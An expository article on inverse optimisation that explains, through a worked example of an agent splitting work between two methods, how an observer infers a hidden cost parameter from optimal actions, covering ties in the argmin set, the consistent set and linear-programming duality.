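# Inverse optimisation: inferring an agent's hidden utility parameter from its optimal actions

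## The observer's problem: from an agent's actions back to its hidden parameter

Inverse optimisation is the problem of inferring what an agent was trying to minimise or maximise from its actions. Ordinary optimisation starts from an objective and constraints and computes the best decision. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in the survey *Inverse Optimization*, describe the reverse process, which takes decisions as input and finds an objective, or constraints, that make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal. For example, an observer might see a truck driver's route and the road map, and assume that the driver chose well by the driver's own standards. The observer cannot see how much the driver minds a bad road compared with a litre of fuel, and tries to infer that number from the route.

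Economists usually write these problems in terms of utility, which agents maximise, and operations researchers in terms of cost, which agents minimise. Utility here is the negative of cost.

### The forward problem and its inverse

The forward problem is the one the agent solves. The agent chooses an action x. The context u collects the visible circumstances of the choice, such as prices or the weather, and the feasible set X(u) holds every action open to the agent in that context. The parameter θ (theta) stands for the hidden numbers in the agent's cost function f. The agent's task is then to

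minimise f(x, u, θ) over all x in X(u).

The lowest cost is a single number, but more than one action may attain it. The solution is therefore a set, the argmin set (short for "argument of the minimum"):

S(u, θ) = { x in X(u) : f(x, u, θ) ≤ f(z, u, θ) for every z in X(u) }.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows u and x and looks for θ. A candidate θ explains the action x if x belongs to S(u, θ). All allowed parameters that pass this test make up the consistent set, which Chan and colleagues call the inverse-feasible set. If the observer has several actions, θ must pass the test for each of them.

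The cost function takes both u and θ as inputs. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) distinguish the two by assuming that the observer knows u, which may change from one observation to the next, but does not know θ, which stays the same throughout. In their example, a person sets an air conditioner, and the context u is the outside temperature. The parameter θ has two components, one for how the person trades comfort against energy use and one that fixes the preferred indoor temperature relative to the temperature outside. Observations from a hot day and a mild day therefore have different values of u but the same θ.

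### A job split between two methods

For example, suppose an agent has a job to finish and can split the work between two methods, spending x₁ hours on method 1 and x₂ hours on method 2. The job needs at least four hours of work, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4. It must also yield at least six units of output. An hour of method 1 yields one unit and an hour of method 2 yields three, so x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6. Neither method is available for more than eight hours.

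Each hour of method 1 burdens the agent by t and each hour of method 2 by 1 − t, where t lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The total burden is

t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂.

The observer knows everything here except t.

We require the two burdens to add up to one because only their ratio affects the agent's choices. An agent with hourly burdens of 4 and 6 ranks every split of the job exactly as an agent with burdens of 0.4 and 0.6 does, so an observer could not tell the two apart from their actions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) states more generally that when the cost is linear in θ, multiplying θ by a positive number leaves the argmin set unchanged. A rule that fixes the scale is called a normalisation. This one also excludes the case in which both burdens are zero and every split is trivially optimal.

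The feasible splits form a polygon with six corners, and since the burden is linear, at least one corner attains the lowest value. Three of the corners, (8,0), (8,8) and (0,8), use at least as many hours of each method as some other corner does, so their burden is never lower than that corner's, and only the remaining three need to be compared.

| Split (x₁, x₂) | Total burden | Best when |
|---|---|---|
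| (6,0) | 6t | t ≤ 1/4 |
| (3,1) | 1 + 2t | 1/4 ≤ t ≤ 1/2 |
| (0,4) | 4 − 4t | t ≥ 1/2 |

We get the last column by comparing the burdens of neighbouring splits. The split (6,0) is no worse than (3,1) when 6t ≤ 1 + 2t, which means t ≤ 1/4, and (3,1) is no worse than (0,4) when 1 + 2t ≤ 4 − 4t, which means t ≤ 1/2. At t = 0.3, the three burdens are 1.8, 1.6 and 2.8, so the agent mixes the methods. An agent who hardly minds method 1 does the whole job that way, even though it takes six hours instead of four.

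In the same example, the observer works backwards from the agent's actions to t. After seeing three hours of method 1 and one of method 2, the observer can conclude only that t lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

Two kinds of multiplicity limit what the observer can infer. First, one parameter can make many actions optimal. At t = 1/2, the splits (3,1) and (0,4) both cost 2, as does every mixture of the two, so even an observer who knew t exactly could not tell which of them the agent would choose. Second, one action can be optimal for many parameters, as (3,1) is for an interval of values of t. Watching the agent repeat the same choice in the same circumstances does not narrow that interval, a point that *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) makes for corner solutions in general. The agent is indifferent between corners at t = 1/4 and t = 1/2, which are also the ends of the interval that the observer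 infers.

### What the observer has to assume

The interval from 1/4 to 1/2 is reliable only if the observer knows the feasible set and has the right form for the cost, and the agent is an optimiser whose parameter doesn't change. Each of these assumptions can fail.

Suppose the equipment for method 1 was available for only three hours that day, and the observer did not know it. An agent with t = 0.1 would have preferred six hours of method 1, at a burden of 0.6, but had to settle for (3,1), at a burden of 1.2. The observer, working from the wrong polygon, would still infer a t between 1/4 and 1/2, mistaking a constraint for a preference. Most of the literature takes the constraints as known and infers the cost. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) instead infer the constraints of a linear problem from a known cost and a set of observations. Inferring both at once is harder because, as in the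 example, a missing option and a distaste for that option can produce the same behaviour.

The form of the cost function matters just as much. Iraj and Terekhov (2021), in *Comparing Inverse Optimization and Machine Learning Methods for Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, tested this by generating choices from problems whose true costs they knew. They ran one inverse method twice, once with the correct form and once with a form that replaced a context-dependent term with a fixed average. With the correct form, the error in predicting new choices was close to zero. With the wrong form it was about 8 per cent, and it stayed there as the number of observations rose from 1 to 500. Some of the persistent error is probably due to the method, which Aswani and colleagues proved can settle on wrong values even with unlimited data. But no method can recover a dependence on context that the observer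 has left out of the cost function.

Assuming that the agent acts optimally rules out little unless the observer also limits the cost functions under consideration. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that with a free choice of loss function one can call any control system optimal, including an unstable one. The two-method example can be refuted because it allows only burdens of the form t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂. The split (4,4) has a burden of 4 for every t, while the burden of (3,1) is never more than 3, so no value of t can explain an agent who chooses (4,4). But an observer who is willing to change the cost function can easily write down one that is lowest at (4,4).

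Whether the parameter is stable matters once there is more than one observation. Suppose the agent picks (6,0) on Monday and (0,4) on Tuesday, for the same job under the same constraints. Monday's choice requires t ≤ 1/4 and Tuesday's requires t ≥ 1/2, so no single t explains both. The agent's tastes may have changed overnight, the agent may have made a mistake, or the observer may have missed a restriction on one of the days. The observer cannot tell which from the two choices alone.

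### Where the problem came from

Several fields arrived at this problem separately, and each was asking something slightly different.

In economics, the starting point is revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase is evidence that the shopper prefers the first. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour from the concept of utility altogether by stating its axioms in terms of choices from budget sets, an aim close to the opposite of recovering a hidden utility function. By 1947 Samuelson allowed that the two approaches could be complementary, and later economists stressed that axioms about demand and axioms about preferences are equivalent. Because of this equivalence, an observer can infer preferences from choices.

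*Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) traces a related problem in the calculus of variations, finding an optimisation principle behind a given differential equation, to the nineteenth century. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal, which allows for several explanations of the same law. A control law is a rule that turns the state of a system into a control input. For linear systems with one control input and quadratic losses, Kalman showed that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference, which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. In engineering terms, the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the components. Some stabilising laws fail this test, so, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality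 Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts, Kalman concluded that not every stabilising law is optimal for some meaningful cost.

Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's question to people. They took published mathematical models of human operators in manual control tasks and computed the performance indices that those operators would have been optimising. The results were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with operators optimising. They also cited a finding from filtering theory that complicates the inference. For certain random signals, the predictor that minimises the mean squared error also minimises every other symmetric error measure that grows with the size of the error. The same behaviour may therefore be optimal for many costs with quite different shapes.

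Operations researchers came to the subject through road traffic and seismology. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, observed that road planners estimate what each stretch of road costs a driver, but that the cost as the driver perceives it is complicated and often different. Their method takes some routes that drivers use and adjusts the planners' estimates as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, so that each of those routes is a shortest path. The same mathematics applies to seismic waves, which reach a recording station by the fastest path through the rock. In that case the hidden parameters are travel times between underground cells, and no agent chooses the path.

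Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, credited Burton and Toint with starting the interest among mathematical programmers, and gave the field its standard form. Given a prior guess at the cost vector and a feasible action, they look for the cost vector nearest the guess that makes the action optimal. Their central result is that when the agent's problem is a linear program (a linear cost with linear constraints), the inverse problem is too, provided distance is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. So the observer's computation need not be much harder than the agent's.

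All of this early work assumed that some parameter fits the observed actions exactly. An exact fit is rare in real records because people make mistakes, measurements contain errors and models are simplified. In the past fifteen years or so, much of the research has moved to finding the parameter that best fits a noisy record.

### Estimating a parameter and setting one

Route choice remains one of the main uses. Chan and colleagues describe a route recommendation system for long-haul truck drivers in the Swedish forest industry that scores each path by a weighted sum of penalties for factors such as fuel, road quality and safety. The designers collected routes that drivers preferred and solved an inverse problem for the weights that come closest to making those routes optimal. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, learned the preferences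 of Amazon delivery drivers from thousands of real routes, and their model's score ranks second against the 48 models in the final round of Amazon's public research challenge. The form of the cost also matters. Using the same data, *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that drivers tend strongly to group their stops by zone, whereas a textbook model would have them minimise total travel time. It also reports that a model with rules for this grouping predicts new routes substantially better than models that learn only the cost of travel between pairs of stops.

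In radiation therapy, the planner weighs the dose to the tumour against damage to nearby organs, and clinics have traditionally found the weights by trial and error. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) instead derives them from past prostate cancer treatments, by searching for weights under which the optimiser approximately reproduces each plan. Having several possible explanations does little harm if the only goal is to reproduce the plan, since any t between 1/4 and 1/2 reproduces (3,1). It matters when someone reads the weights as the clinician's actual priorities, or applies them to a patient with a different anatomy.

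In all these problems, the agent has a true parameter that the observer wants to estimate. The same mathematics also applies when someone can set part of the parameter. Ahuja and Orlin give the example of road tolls. Drivers who each minimise their own travel cost may together produce a worse traffic pattern than necessary, and a planner can look for the smallest tolls that would lead them to choose the better pattern. The planner already knows the drivers' costs, so the target pattern is a goal rather than evidence for estimating them.

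The two-method example shows the difference. Suppose a manager knows that t = 0.4, so the agent will choose (3,1), but wants the whole job done by method 1. The manager can offer a subsidy of s for each hour of method 1, which lowers its hourly burden to 0.4 − s. The agent's total burden is then 1.8 − 3s for (3,1) and 2.4 − 6s for (6,0), and the two are equal at s = 0.2. Many subsidies above that level will work, and the manager can choose one just above 0.2 to save money. An observer estimating t can't choose in this way, because only one value in the interval is the agent's own. The manager still has to allow for more than one action being optimal, since at a subsidy of exactly 0.2 both splits are optimal and the agent may well carry on with (3,1).

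## The argmin set: parameter values at which several actions are equally good

When the argmin set S(u, θ) contains more than one action, those actions are tied for the lowest cost. To study when this happens, mathematicians treat S as a set-valued map, which assigns a set to each input. If the cost is continuous and the feasible set is closed, bounded and not empty, S(u, θ) contains at least one action and may contain infinitely many.

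The context stays fixed in the two-method example, so the argmin set depends only on t.

| Value of t | Optimal splits (x₁, x₂) | Lowest burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the edge from (6,0) to (8,0) | 0 |
| between 0 and 1/4 | (6,0) only | 6t |
| 1/4 | the edge from (6,0) to (3,1) | 1.5 |
| between 1/4 and 1/2 | (3,1) only | 1 + 2t |
| 1/2 | the edge from (3,1) to (0,4) | 2 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | (0,4) only | 4 − 4t |
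| 1 | the edge from (0,4) to (0,8) | 0 |

The ties at 1/4 and 1/2 come from trade-offs between the two methods. At t = 1/4, an hour of method 2 burdens the agent three times as much as an hour of method 1, but along the edge from (6,0) to (3,1) each extra hour of method 2 saves three hours of method 1, so the total burden stays the same. The ties at 0 and 1 occur because the agent doesn't mind one of the methods at all. At t = 0 that is method 1, so eight hours of it are as good as six, and the edge ends at eight only because of the eight-hour cap.

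A split between the endpoints of an edge is optimal at only one value of t. For example, (1.5, 2.5), the midpoint between (3,1) and (0,4), has burden 1.5t + 2.5(1 − t) = 2.5 − t. This is at most the burden of (3,1), 1 + 2t, when t ≥ 1/2, and at most the burden of (0,4), 4 − 4t, when t ≤ 1/2. Both conditions hold only at t = 1/2, so an agent who chose (1.5, 2.5) would reveal t exactly, unlike one who chose (3,1).

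### Approaching a boundary value

As t rises from 0.4 towards 1/2, the optimal split stays at (3,1), and (3,1) is still optimal at t = 1/2. This is an instance of the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. The theorem requires a continuous cost and a closed and bounded feasible set that changes continuously with the context. Under those conditions, the lowest cost is a continuous function of the parameter, and the argmin set is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of parameters converges to θ, and actions that are optimal for those parameters converge to an action x, then x is optimal for θ.

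Suppose the feasible set is fixed. Let xₙ be optimal for θₙ, with xₙ → x and θₙ → θ, and let z be any feasible action. Then f(xₙ, θₙ) ≤ f(z, θₙ) for every n, and by continuity f(x, θ) ≤ f(z, θ). Since this holds for every feasible z, x is optimal for θ.

If the feasible set changes discontinuously, a limit of optimal actions may not be optimal. Suppose a shopper has no money and wants up to one unit of a good. At any positive price the shopper can afford none, so the optimal purchase is zero. At a price of zero the feasible set expands, and the optimal purchase is one unit. As the price falls to zero, the optimal purchases converge to zero, but buying nothing is not optimal when the price is zero.

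Upper hemicontinuity allows the argmin set to grow suddenly at a boundary value, but an action that stays optimal as t approaches that value must also be optimal at it. For example, the split (1.5, 2.5) is optimal at t = 1/2, but the only optimal split is (3, 1) at t = 0.499 and (0, 4) at t = 0.501, and neither is close to (1.5, 2.5).

Estimates of θ can converge to the true value while the predicted set of optimal actions remains different from the true set. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization* (Aswani, 2017) gives a minimal example in which S(θ) is {1} for positive θ, {−1} for negative θ and the whole interval from −1 to 1 at θ = 0. If the true value is 0 and an observer's successive estimates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimates converge to 0, but the predicted set is always {1}. Such jumps in S(θ) can also make a measure of fit discontinuous,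 which is why Aswani and colleagues had to smooth theirs before proving that their estimates converge.

### Costs that leave no room for ties

Two different actions cannot tie for the lowest cost if the cost is strictly convex in the action and the feasible set is convex. Strict convexity means that the midpoint of any two different actions has a lower cost than the average of their costs. If two different actions tied for the lowest cost, their midpoint would be feasible, because the set is convex, and would have a lower cost than either of them, so neither would be optimal.

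For example, suppose that each further hour of a method is more tiring than the last, so that the burden is t·x₁² + (1 − t)·x₂². For t between 1/4 and 1, the best split is now (4 − 4t, 4t). As t increases over this range, the best split moves continuously from (3,1) to (0,4), passing through (2,2) at t = 1/2, instead of jumping from one to the other. The maximum theorem implies this continuity because each argmin set now holds a single action, and upper hemicontinuity is then the same as ordinary continuity.

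The exceptions in this example are t = 0 and t = 1. At t = 0 the burden is x₂², which isn't strictly convex because it doesn't depend on x₁. All points on the edge from (6,0) to (8,0) therefore still tie. Ties can also return if the feasible set isn't convex. If the agent can work only whole hours, then (3,1) and (2,2) both have a burden of 4 at t = 3/8, and the agent can't choose the better split halfway between them.

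Strict convexity also helps only when the agent optimises exactly. Aswani points out that an agent who accepts any action within some margin of the best has a whole set of acceptable actions, even when the cost is strictly convex.

### Why ties are rare when costs are linear

Linear costs are not strictly convex, and four values of t in the table each have infinitely many optimal splits. But these are only four of all the numbers between 0 and 1. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* proves a general version of this observation.

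Let the cost be θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, and let the feasible set be a bounded polyhedron, which is a region enclosed by finitely many linear constraints. Such a region has finitely many corners, or vertices.

1. The optimal actions form a polyhedron of their own, and each of its vertices is a vertex of the feasible set. To see why, suppose an optimal action is the midpoint of two feasible actions. Neither can cost less than the optimum, and their costs average to the optimum, so both are optimal too. An action that isn't a midpoint within the optimal set therefore isn't a midpoint within the feasible set either.
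2. If more than one action is optimal, the optimal set has at least two vertices, v and w. They cost the same, so θ·(v − w) = 0. Geometrically, θ is orthogonal to the direction from w to v.
3. The parameters orthogonal to a given direction form a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume. With N vertices there are at most N(N − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, and finitely many sets of zero volume have zero volume together.

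If θ is drawn from a distribution with a density, sets of zero volume have probability zero, so the agent has a unique optimal action with probability one, and that action is a vertex. Dividing θ by its length to fix its scale doesn't change this, because rescaling a vector doesn't affect which directions it is orthogonal to. For unbounded polyhedra, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* adds the directions of the infinite edges to the list. The list is still finite, and the conclusion holds whenever a lowest cost exists.

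In the two-method example θ is (t, 1 − t). The direction from (0,4) to (3,1) is (3, −3), and θ is orthogonal to it when 3t − 3(1 − t) = 0, or t = 1/2. Orthogonality is necessary for two splits to tie for best, but not sufficient. The direction from (0,4) to (6,0) is (6, −4), which is orthogonal to θ at t = 0.4. Both splits then have a burden of 2.4, but (3,1) has a burden of 1.8, so neither is optimal.

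Olvi Mangasarian published a theorem in 1979 stating that a solution to a linear program is unique if and only if it remains a solution after every sufficiently small change in the cost vector. *Modelling the Bid and Ask Prices of Illiquid CDSs* (2014), a paper on pricing credit default swaps, uses this theorem to show that a linear program with a random cost vector has at most one solution. The split (3,1) meets the theorem's condition at t = 0.3, because it stays optimal for every t from 0.25 to 0.5, but not at t = 0.5, where even a slight increase in t makes (0,4) strictly better.

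### Reading ties from the lowest cost

A second proof uses V(θ), the lowest cost the agent can achieve, instead of counting vertices. For any fixed action x, the cost θ·x is linear in θ. V is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, which means its graph never bends upwards. In the two-method example, V(t) is the smallest of 6t, 1 + 2t and 4 − 4t. It rises with slope 6 until t = 1/4, then with slope 2 until t = 1/2, and then falls with slope −4.

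The burden t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂ equals x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂), so its slope in t is x₁ − x₂. This is 6 for (6,0), 2 for (3,1) and −4 for (0,4), so you can tell the action from the slope. When the agent switches from one split to another, the slope changes and the graph has a kink, and every tie between t = 0 and t = 1 is at one of these kinks.

With more parameters, a supergradient plays the role of the slope. A vector g is a supergradient of V at θ if

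V(φ) ≤ V(θ) + g·(φ − θ) for every parameter φ.

Every optimal action is a supergradient of V. If x is optimal for θ, the agent could still choose x under any other parameter φ, with objective value φ·x, so V(φ) ≤ φ·x. Since φ·x = θ·x + x·(φ − θ) = V(θ) + x·(φ − θ), this gives V(φ) ≤ V(θ) + x·(φ − θ), which is the inequality that defines a supergradient at θ. Where V is differentiable, it has only one supergradient, so at most one action can be optimal. A concave function with finite values is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume.

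*Generic identifiability and second-order sufficiency in tame convex optimization* (Bolte, Daniilidis and Lewis, 2009) gives this argument for maximisation over any closed, bounded and convex feasible set. There the converse also holds, so the supergradients are exactly the optimal actions. The feasible set can be a disc or have infinitely many corners, where the three-step proof doesn't apply because it needs a finite list. The half of the argument that rules out ties doesn't need convexity, so it also covers an agent who can work only whole hours.

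Bolte and colleagues also prove that, for almost every cost vector, each alternative is worse than the best action by at least a constant times its squared distance from that action, which is a stronger result than uniqueness. The constant depends on the cost vector and may be tiny. They show that if finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the feasible set, the exceptional cost vectors form a set of lower dimension. Without such a restriction, ties can occur arbitrarily close to every parameter even when they have probability zero, as happens for some convex regions with infinitely many edges.

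Similar results hold for costs that aren't linear. According to *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization* (2010), the sum of any convex cost and a linear term has at most one minimiser for almost every choice of that term. Cox's *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity* (2018) proves that a nonconvex random objective can have a unique minimum with probability one, and applies the result to statistical estimators such as maximum likelihood.

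### When ties matter anyway

Ignoring ties and treating the optimal action as an ordinary function of θ can mislead an observer, partly because near-ties have positive probability. At t = 0.49 the burdens of (3,1) and (0,4) are 1.98 and 2.04, so a slightly careless agent might choose either. If t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that the burdens of the best and next-best corners differ by 0.06 or less.

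Exact ties can also be common. The proofs assume that the context is fixed and that θ is then drawn from a distribution spread over every direction of the parameter space, but real problems can violate either assumption.

Ties are more common when the agent weighs the two burdens coarsely. If it weighs them to the nearest quarter, so that t is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, four of the five possible values produce a tie. If it weighs them to the nearest hundredth, only 4 of the 101 possible values do. The isolation lemma, which Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1987, gives a general bound. Suppose an agent chooses a set of tasks from a list of acceptable sets, and each of n tasks has a burden drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to N. The chance of a tie for the best set is then at most n/N. To see why, suppose the burdens of all tasks but one are fixed.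 The remaining task belongs to every best set if its burden is below some threshold and to none if its burden is above it. A tie means that at least one task is in some best sets but not others, so its burden must equal its threshold. The chance of this is at most 1/N for each task, and adding up over the tasks gives n/N. With 20 tasks and burdens up to 1,000, ties happen at most 2 per cent of the time. With burdens up to 10, the bound is useless because it is greater than 1.

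Ties are common in the optimisation problems that people give computers to solve. Gamrath, Berthold and Salvagnin (2020), in *An exploratory computational analysis of dual degeneracy in mixed-integer programming*, examined 440 benchmark problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers start by dropping that requirement and solving the resulting linear program. In 87.5 per cent of the problems, the solution was dual degenerate, meaning that some variable outside the solver's current working set could enter it without changing the objective value. Dual degeneracy does not guarantee a second optimal solution, so Gamrath and colleagues also checked which variables could change their values without worsening the objective. Among problems that needed a search at least 20 levels deep, only 8.3 per cent had no whole-number variable that could change. These figures describe the linear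 programs, and restoring the whole-number requirement may eliminate some of the ties. Modellers also chose the objective coefficients, which may be rounder than a person's real preferences. Still, an observer who models an agent with round numbers will often have ties in the model, even if the agent is never indifferent.

**Symmetric problems.** A driver on a round trip can usually go either way round, and if every road's burden is the same in both directions, the clockwise and anticlockwise trips tie for every possible θ. The same happens in the two-method example if method 2 has two identical workstations. The agent's burdens are then (t, 1 − t, 1 − t), which is orthogonal to (0, 1, −1) for every t. One of the hyperplanes in the proof therefore contains every allowed parameter, so its zero volume doesn't show that ties are rare among those parameters. For every t strictly between 1/4 and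 1, the agent uses method 2 and is indifferent between the workstations.

A zero weight can make several actions equally good, and zero weights are common because most agents are indifferent to most features of their actions. Nishikawa, Gulbahce and Motter (2009), in *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization*, studied models of single-celled organisms in which the action is a list of reaction rates. They proved that a randomly drawn linear objective has a single corner as its optimum with probability one. But the usual objective is growth, which puts weight on only one rate, and many combinations of rates achieve maximal growth.

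The choice among these combinations affected the results. Nishikawa and colleagues found that a growth-maximising cell uses about 300 reactions in each of four organisms. That number came from a solver that stops at the edge of the optimal set. They proved that almost all optimal states have the maximum number of active reactions possible at the optimum, which is considerably more than 300. They argue that solutions at the edge are realistic if cells have additional objectives. They may well be right, but then the lower number results from those objectives as well as growth.

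In symmetric problems and problems with zero weights, an observer can often still predict the features of the action that the agent cares about, such as distance, fuel or hours spent on each method. Suppose the cost is θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …, where the φs measure these features. The supergradient argument then applies to the features instead of the action itself. If the weights have a density, then with probability one all optimal actions have the same features, even if the actions differ. For example, the two round trips have the same length and use the same fuel. The agent with two workstations spends a predictable total time on method 2, and every growth-maximising state has the same growth rate.

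**Contexts that depend on the parameter.** For any fixed context, almost every θ gives a unique optimum. This doesn't guarantee that almost every θ does so in every context, and someone who chooses the context may steer towards a tie. For example, the manager who subsidises each hour of method 1 tries to pay as little as possible, and the smallest subsidy that could work creates a tie.

An observer trying to learn t has a similar problem. Suppose t is between 1/4 and 1/2. The agent switches from (3,1) to method 1 alone when the subsidy reaches (4t − 1)/3, which lies between 0 and 1/3. The observer can search for this point by offering a subsidy of 1/6, observing the agent's choice, and halving the remaining interval each time. If t has a density, the chance of offering exactly the critical subsidy is still zero. But after ten answers, the two burdens differ by less than 0.001 at the next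 offer, so a very small mistake by the agent could send the search the wrong way. A more efficient search reaches these near-ties sooner.

*On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related gap between "almost every" and "every" in bilevel problems, where a leader's choice sets the terms of a follower's optimisation problem, as the manager's subsidy does for the agent. Researchers usually assume regularity conditions that make the follower's solution respond smoothly to the leader's choice. Jiang and colleagues prove that after a small random change to the follower's problem, these conditions hold at almost every choice of the leader. They also construct problems in which no sufficiently small change can make the conditions hold at every choice. The choices where the conditions fail have zero volume, but the formulas that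 the leader would use to improve the choice become unreliable throughout a neighbourhood of each one. These conditions aren't the same as the absence of ties, but ties can also matter to a leader whose best choice lies at or near one, even if they occur at almost no parameter values.

**Mixed-strategy equilibria.** In some games, each player has to randomise to avoid being predictable. A player who minimises expected cost will randomise only between equally good actions, so ties are part of the equilibrium.

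For example, a driver can buy a parking ticket for 5 dollars or risk a fine of 50. The driver minds a dollar of fine θ times as much as a dollar spent on a ticket, with θ above 0.1. An inspector can patrol at a cost of 10 dollars, and keeps the fine if the driver has no ticket. If the inspector always patrolled, the driver would always pay, so the inspector would do better not to patrol. But the driver would never pay if there were no patrols, which would make patrolling worthwhile again, so in equilibrium both randomise. The driver is indifferent when the inspector patrols with probability p such that 5 = 50θp, or p = 1/(10θ). The inspector is indifferent when the driver fails to pay with probability q such that 10 = 50q, or q = 0.2.

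If θ is drawn from any density on values above 0.1, the driver is indifferent with probability one, because the inspector's patrol rate, which is part of the driver's context, adjusts to θ so as to create the tie. Within this range, the driver goes without a ticket one day in five whatever θ is, so one has to infer θ from the patrol rate rather than from the driver's own behaviour. For example, patrols on 5 per cent of days imply that θ = 2.

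John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that many mixed equilibria don't require exact indifference. If each player's costs vary slightly from day to day in ways the other can't see, each player almost always has a strictly best action, and the frequencies of their actions over many days come close to those of the mixed equilibrium. But the observer can predict a given day's action only by knowing that day's small variations in cost, which are even harder to observe than θ.

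At an exact tie, the observer can still predict the lowest cost, which is a single number and, under the conditions of the maximum theorem, changes continuously with the parameter. An observer who knows that t = 1/2 knows that the agent's cost will be 2. But if the observer predicts (3,1) and the agent chooses (0,4), the prediction is off by three hours for each method. Only a tie-breaking rule could have prevented this error, and the cost function doesn't supply one.

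## The consistent set: all parameters that make an observed action optimal

The consistent set holds every allowed parameter under which the observed action x costs no more than any feasible alternative:

C(u, x) = { allowed θ : f(x, u, θ) ≤ f(z, u, θ) for every z in X(u) }.

This is the argmin relation read in the other direction, because θ is in C(u, x) exactly when x is in S(u, θ).

If the cost is θ·x, each alternative z gives one inequality, θ·(z − x) ≥ 0, which is linear in θ. The parameters that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex cone, so sums and positive multiples of consistent parameters are also consistent. The cone always contains the zero parameter, which the normalisation excludes.

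For the split (3,1) in the two-method example, only the comparisons with (6,0) and (0,4) matter. They require 3θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 0 and −3θ₁ + 3θ₂ ≥ 0, so θ₂ must lie between θ₁ and 3θ₁. Plotted with θ₁ and θ₂ as axes, this set is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The line of normalised parameters (t, 1 − t) lies inside the wedge from t = 1/4 to t = 1/2.

*On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) describes the same set in terms of actions. Each consistent parameter corresponds to an inequality that holds for every feasible action and holds with equality at the observed one. For example, at t = 0.3, the line 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ = 1.6 passes through (3,1) and has the whole polygon on one side. The line can be tilted around (3,1) until it lies along an edge of the polygon, and the range of possible tilts is the consistent set.

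### Reading the set from the binding constraints

When the cost and the constraints are all linear, the observer doesn't have to compare the action with every alternative. Write the constraints as Ax ≥ b, so that the i-th one is aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ. The constraint binds at x if aᵢ·x = bᵢ. The vector aᵢ is its normal, which is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points into the feasible side. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, show that a feasible action x is optimal for θ if and only if

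θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the constraints that bind at x.

It is easy to check that such a θ makes x optimal. For any feasible z,

θ·(z − x) = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·z − bᵢ) ≥ 0,

because neither factor in any term is negative. For the converse, suppose that θ is not a combination of this kind. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then guarantees a direction d with θ·d < 0 and aᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every binding constraint. A small step from x along d respects the binding constraints, and the others have slack to spare. The step therefore leads to a cheaper feasible action, and x was not optimal.

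Textbooks on linear programming usually split the condition in two. Dual feasibility requires nonnegative weights λᵢ on all the constraints, binding or not, with θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ. Complementary slackness requires λᵢ(aᵢ·x − bᵢ) = 0 for each constraint, so any constraint with slack has a weight of zero. Each weight is the rate at which the agent's lowest burden rises as that constraint is tightened. In the two-method example, the work requirement has normal (1,1) and the output requirement has normal (1,3). At t = 0.3 we have (0.3, 0.7) = 0.1·(1,1) + 0.2·(1,3), so requiring one more hour of work would raise the lowest burden by 0.1, and requiring one more unit of output would raise it by 0.2. Slightly tightening a constraint that has slack would not change the lowest burden, which is why its weight is zero.

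The table applies the rule to several observed splits.

| Observed split | Normals of the binding constraints | Consistent values of t |
|---|---|---|
| (6,0) | (1,3) and (0,1) | 0 to 1/4 |
| between (6,0) and (3,1) | (1,3) | 1/4 only |
| (3,1) | (1,3) and (1,1) | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| between (3,1) and (0,4) | (1,1) | 1/2 only |
| (0,4) | (1,1) and (1,0) | 1/2 to 1 |
| (4,4) | none | none |

At (3,1) both requirements bind. Putting all the weight on the output requirement gives the parameter (1/4, 3/4) after normalisation, putting it all on the work requirement gives (1/2, 1/2), and mixtures give every parameter in between. At (1.5, 2.5) the output is nine units and only six are required, so only the work requirement binds. The parameter must then be a multiple of (1,1), so t = 1/2.

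No constraint binds at (4,4), so the sum is empty and only the zero parameter makes that action optimal. The same is true of (3.01, 1.01), although it differs from (3,1) by only a hundredth of an hour for each method. In their paper on goodness of fit, Chan and colleagues treat this sensitivity as the main weakness of exact inverse optimisation, since a small measurement error can move an optimal action into the interior.

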